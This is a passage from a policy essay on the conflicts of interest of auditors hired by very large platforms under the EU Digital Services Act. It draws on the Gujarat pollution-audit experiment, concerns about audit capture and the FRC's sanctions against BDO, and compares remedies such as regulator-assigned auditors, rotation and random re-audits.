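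Because the researchers changed everything at once, they can't say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because an auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee without reporting more accurately, and an auditor who needs the plant's business still profits from a reputation for leniency, even with some checks. The accuracy bonus seems to have had its own effect, since reported pollution jumped in the new system just as the bonus began, but this comparison over time is weaker evidence than the randomised results.

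Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

### How far the result carries to platforms

DSA auditors have the same basic conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors, and the experiment shows that changing how auditors are hired, paid and checked can change what they report. But I would not expect an 80% improvement at platforms.

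The DSA audits had different weaknesses from those in Gujarat, where between 34 and 42 audit firms competed on price and some apparently reported measurements that nobody had taken. Nothing in the published DSA reports suggests that EY or KPMG invented test results. Instead, they used small samples, accepted the platform's own definitions and habitually gave no conclusion during investigations. Repeating the measurements would expose invented data much more easily than it would expose a lenient definition.

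Checking an auditor's work also requires something to measure. Gujarat's limit for suspended particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the colleges could check an auditor's reading by taking their own. An examiner could similarly recalculate how long a platform took to answer complaints, but could not measure whether its protection of teenagers is "proportionate".

Random assignment would also change less in a market with so few firms. If three firms were eligible to audit a platform, a yearly draw would pick the previous auditor again a third of the time, and all three might hope to sell the company other services later. Yearly draws would also waste effort, because each new auditor has to learn how the platform works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive.

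Duflo and colleagues doubt that reputation is enough to keep large audit firms careful, though they accept that these firms' valuable reputations should make them more careful than a small pollution auditor. They cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The study was not an experiment, but the credit rating market is closer to the DSA audit market than Gujarat's pollution audit market is.

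The EU could not easily settle the matter with its own trial, because only 28 services are designated. Suppose it introduced the new system for 14 of them and the share of wrongly favourable opinions fell as much as false readings did in Gujarat. With one overall opinion per service, there might be one wrongly favourable opinion among those 14 services and four among the rest. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time even if the system made no difference.

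### Whether platforms or auditors have the upper hand

*Taming the Few* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2021) uses the term "audit capture" for the danger that very large platforms use their market power against their auditors. *Powerful Platforms Should Be Regulated* (Laux and Sutcliffe, 2022), an interview with Laux, explains how this could happen. Auditors compete for a few large clients and need those clients' data to do the work. The auditors' data scientists may hope for better-paid jobs at the platform. Platforms rehire firms whose work they like, and a few such firms may come to dominate the market.

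Laux compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Three agencies held more than 90% of the market and gave inflated ratings to risky mortgages. They also considered one another's ratings, so having several agencies was less of a safeguard than it seemed.

Both works discuss the proposed DSA, and the final law addresses some of the concerns, for example by giving auditors a right to access the data. But Article 37(3) sets no waiting period for an auditor's staff who want to join the platform, whereas some financial auditors in the EU must wait two years before taking a key management position at a company they audited.

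Terzis and colleagues are more worried about the power of the audit industry. They argue that for over a century, large accounting firms have promoted laws that require audits while resisting laws on how to carry them out. Under the DSA, a platform proposes a benchmark, the auditor comments on it, and the platform may revise it for the following year. Over time, the platform and the auditor can settle what the law means in practice, with little input from researchers or the public.

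They also predicted that auditors would avoid the hardest social questions by taking advantage of a clause that lets them leave out what they could not audit, provided they explain why. Auditors did leave out many duties on systemic risk in the first round, but they mostly blamed open investigations rather than the difficulty of the subject.

EY, KPMG and BDO all withheld conclusions on duties under investigation, in line with guidance from their industry coalition. This shared practice is more consistent with Terzis and colleagues' argument that the industry sets the terms, whoever pays the auditor, than with each platform capturing its own auditor. In that case, auditors' habits should vary with the client. X's replacement of FTI looks more like capture, although X's motive remains unproven.

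If a regulator assigned auditors, a platform could not shop for a lenient one, but the same few firms would still do the audits, using the same methods.

### The case for large audit firms

The accounting profession's record is a reason for caution. In November 2025 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), fined BDO £6.5 million, reduced to £5.85 million because BDO settled. The FRC (2025) found that a senior manager had created false audit evidence between 2015 and 2019 and inserted partners' electronic signatures into reports they hadn't approved. BDO had supervised its audits poorly and responded inadequately to internal reports about the manager. The case was unrelated to BDO's audit of X.

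A smaller case is closer to what could go wrong in a platform audit. The FRC's *Sanctions against BDO LLP and Geraint Jones* (2026) announced a £2 million fine, before discounts, over BDO's 2019 audit of the construction company NMCN. The FRC found that BDO had failed to challenge management's assertions or get enough evidence about long-term contracts, but it did not allege dishonesty or say that the accounts were wrong. DSA auditors also have to question a company's judgements about matters the company understands better than they do.

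Other audit firms have had similar problems to BDO's. The FRC's *Annual Enforcement Review 2025* lists a lack of scepticism and insufficient evidence among the recurring themes of its audit investigations, and records £14.5 million in fines before discounts.

These cases also support an argument for using established firms, because a regulator found and punished the misconduct. A start-up or campaign group that audited a platform badly might face only embarrassment. BDO has to report to the FRC every six months for two years and take reasonable steps to repay fees for the unauthorised reports. Two former audit partners accepted bans on audit work, one for six years and one for three.

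Large firms can also put together a team that covers many languages and legal duties, and they have the money to pay damages. They can lose a client and stay in business, whereas a start-up that earns half its income from one platform may not survive a dispute with it.

BDO was punished for its financial audits, which weakens the argument from discipline. The FRC's *BDO LLP Audit Quality Inspection and Supervision Report 2025* (2025) is part of a programme that assesses whether firms consistently deliver high-quality audits, and the DSA sets up no equivalent for platform audits. Terzis and colleagues add that the EU's transparency rules for financial auditors don't cover audits of algorithms. Accountants' professional bodies may still discipline members for poor work on a DSA audit if someone notices it.

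### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | How it would work | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment by the regulator | The platform can no longer choose or replace its auditor | Staff to run the selection and check for conflicts | Few firms to choose from, and they may try to please the regulator instead |
| Pooled fees | Platforms pay into a fund, which pays auditors a set fee | Somebody has to estimate the cost of each audit | An auditor on a fixed fee saves money by doing less |
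| Compulsory rotation | A new firm reviews the old one's work after a few years | Each new auditor has to learn the platform's systems | The platform still picks the next firm |
| Questions to the outgoing auditor | The regulator and the new auditor ask why the old one left and what it disputed | Very little | The old auditor may want other work from the company and say nothing |
| Re-audits by a public body | Officials repeat a random selection of the auditor's checks | Specialist staff and access to the platform | Hard to apply to vague duties |
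| Joint audits with technical specialists | An accounting firm and a specialist in algorithms share the work | Two teams and more coordination | The accounting firm may bury the specialist's criticism |

Rotating auditors is the most familiar remedy, but Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were misreporting 29% of readings. Research on financial audits has not settled whether rotation makes auditors more independent. Broughton Micova and Calef still recommend faster rotation for DSA audits than for financial ones. A fixed term might work better than a maximum. If a platform had to keep its auditor for four years and then replace it, a harsh opinion in the first year could not cost the auditor the next three years' fees. But the platform could also be stuck with an incompetent auditor, so the regulator would need the power to end the contract early.

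The Commission could question outgoing auditors with little effort, because platforms have rarely changed firms. In X's case, it could have asked FTI whether X had disputed its findings on systemic risk before replacing it. The answer would have come too late to protect FTI's contract, but a platform that expected the question might be more reluctant to replace an auditor that had criticized it.

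Joint audits could bring in smaller firms. France requires companies to appoint two audit firms that work together, which Laux says has helped smaller firms enter the market. The DSA already allows consortia, but the rules could also require a specialist firm to sign and publish its own conclusions so that the lead firm can't soften them. Broughton Micova and Calef would go further and have one organisation audit a platform's risk assessment and another audit its measures against those risks.

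AlgorithmWatch wants the rules to support auditors who have no contract with the platform. These auditors would not risk losing the platform as a client, but they could only supplement the appointed auditor's work, not replace it, because they would lack the same access.

Re-audits are the closest equivalent to the unannounced checks in Gujarat. If each of the 28 services had 30 duties, auditors would reach 840 conclusions a year. Checking a random 20% would require 168 re-audits. If an auditor had wrongly passed a service on four duties, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of those conclusions would be re-audited (1 − 0.8^4). Checking only 5% would require 42 re-audits and reduce that chance to 19%.

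Gujarat's colleges usually returned to repeat the measurements within a couple of weeks, while the pollution was still comparable. Re-audits of a platform's feed would also have to take place soon after the original test, or use saved feeds and logs. Re-audits would work best for questions with a clear answer, such as whether the platform has met its duty to keep a complete advertising repository.

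The Commission could probably begin such checks under its existing power to appoint auditors to help it monitor platforms. Taking the choice of auditor away from the companies would need new rules. If the Commission assigned auditors while also investigating the platforms, a firm that wanted more assignments might be reluctant to clear a company that the Commission suspected. A separate body could instead assign auditors by lottery from among qualified firms, so that neither the platform nor the Commission could reward an auditor for its opinion.
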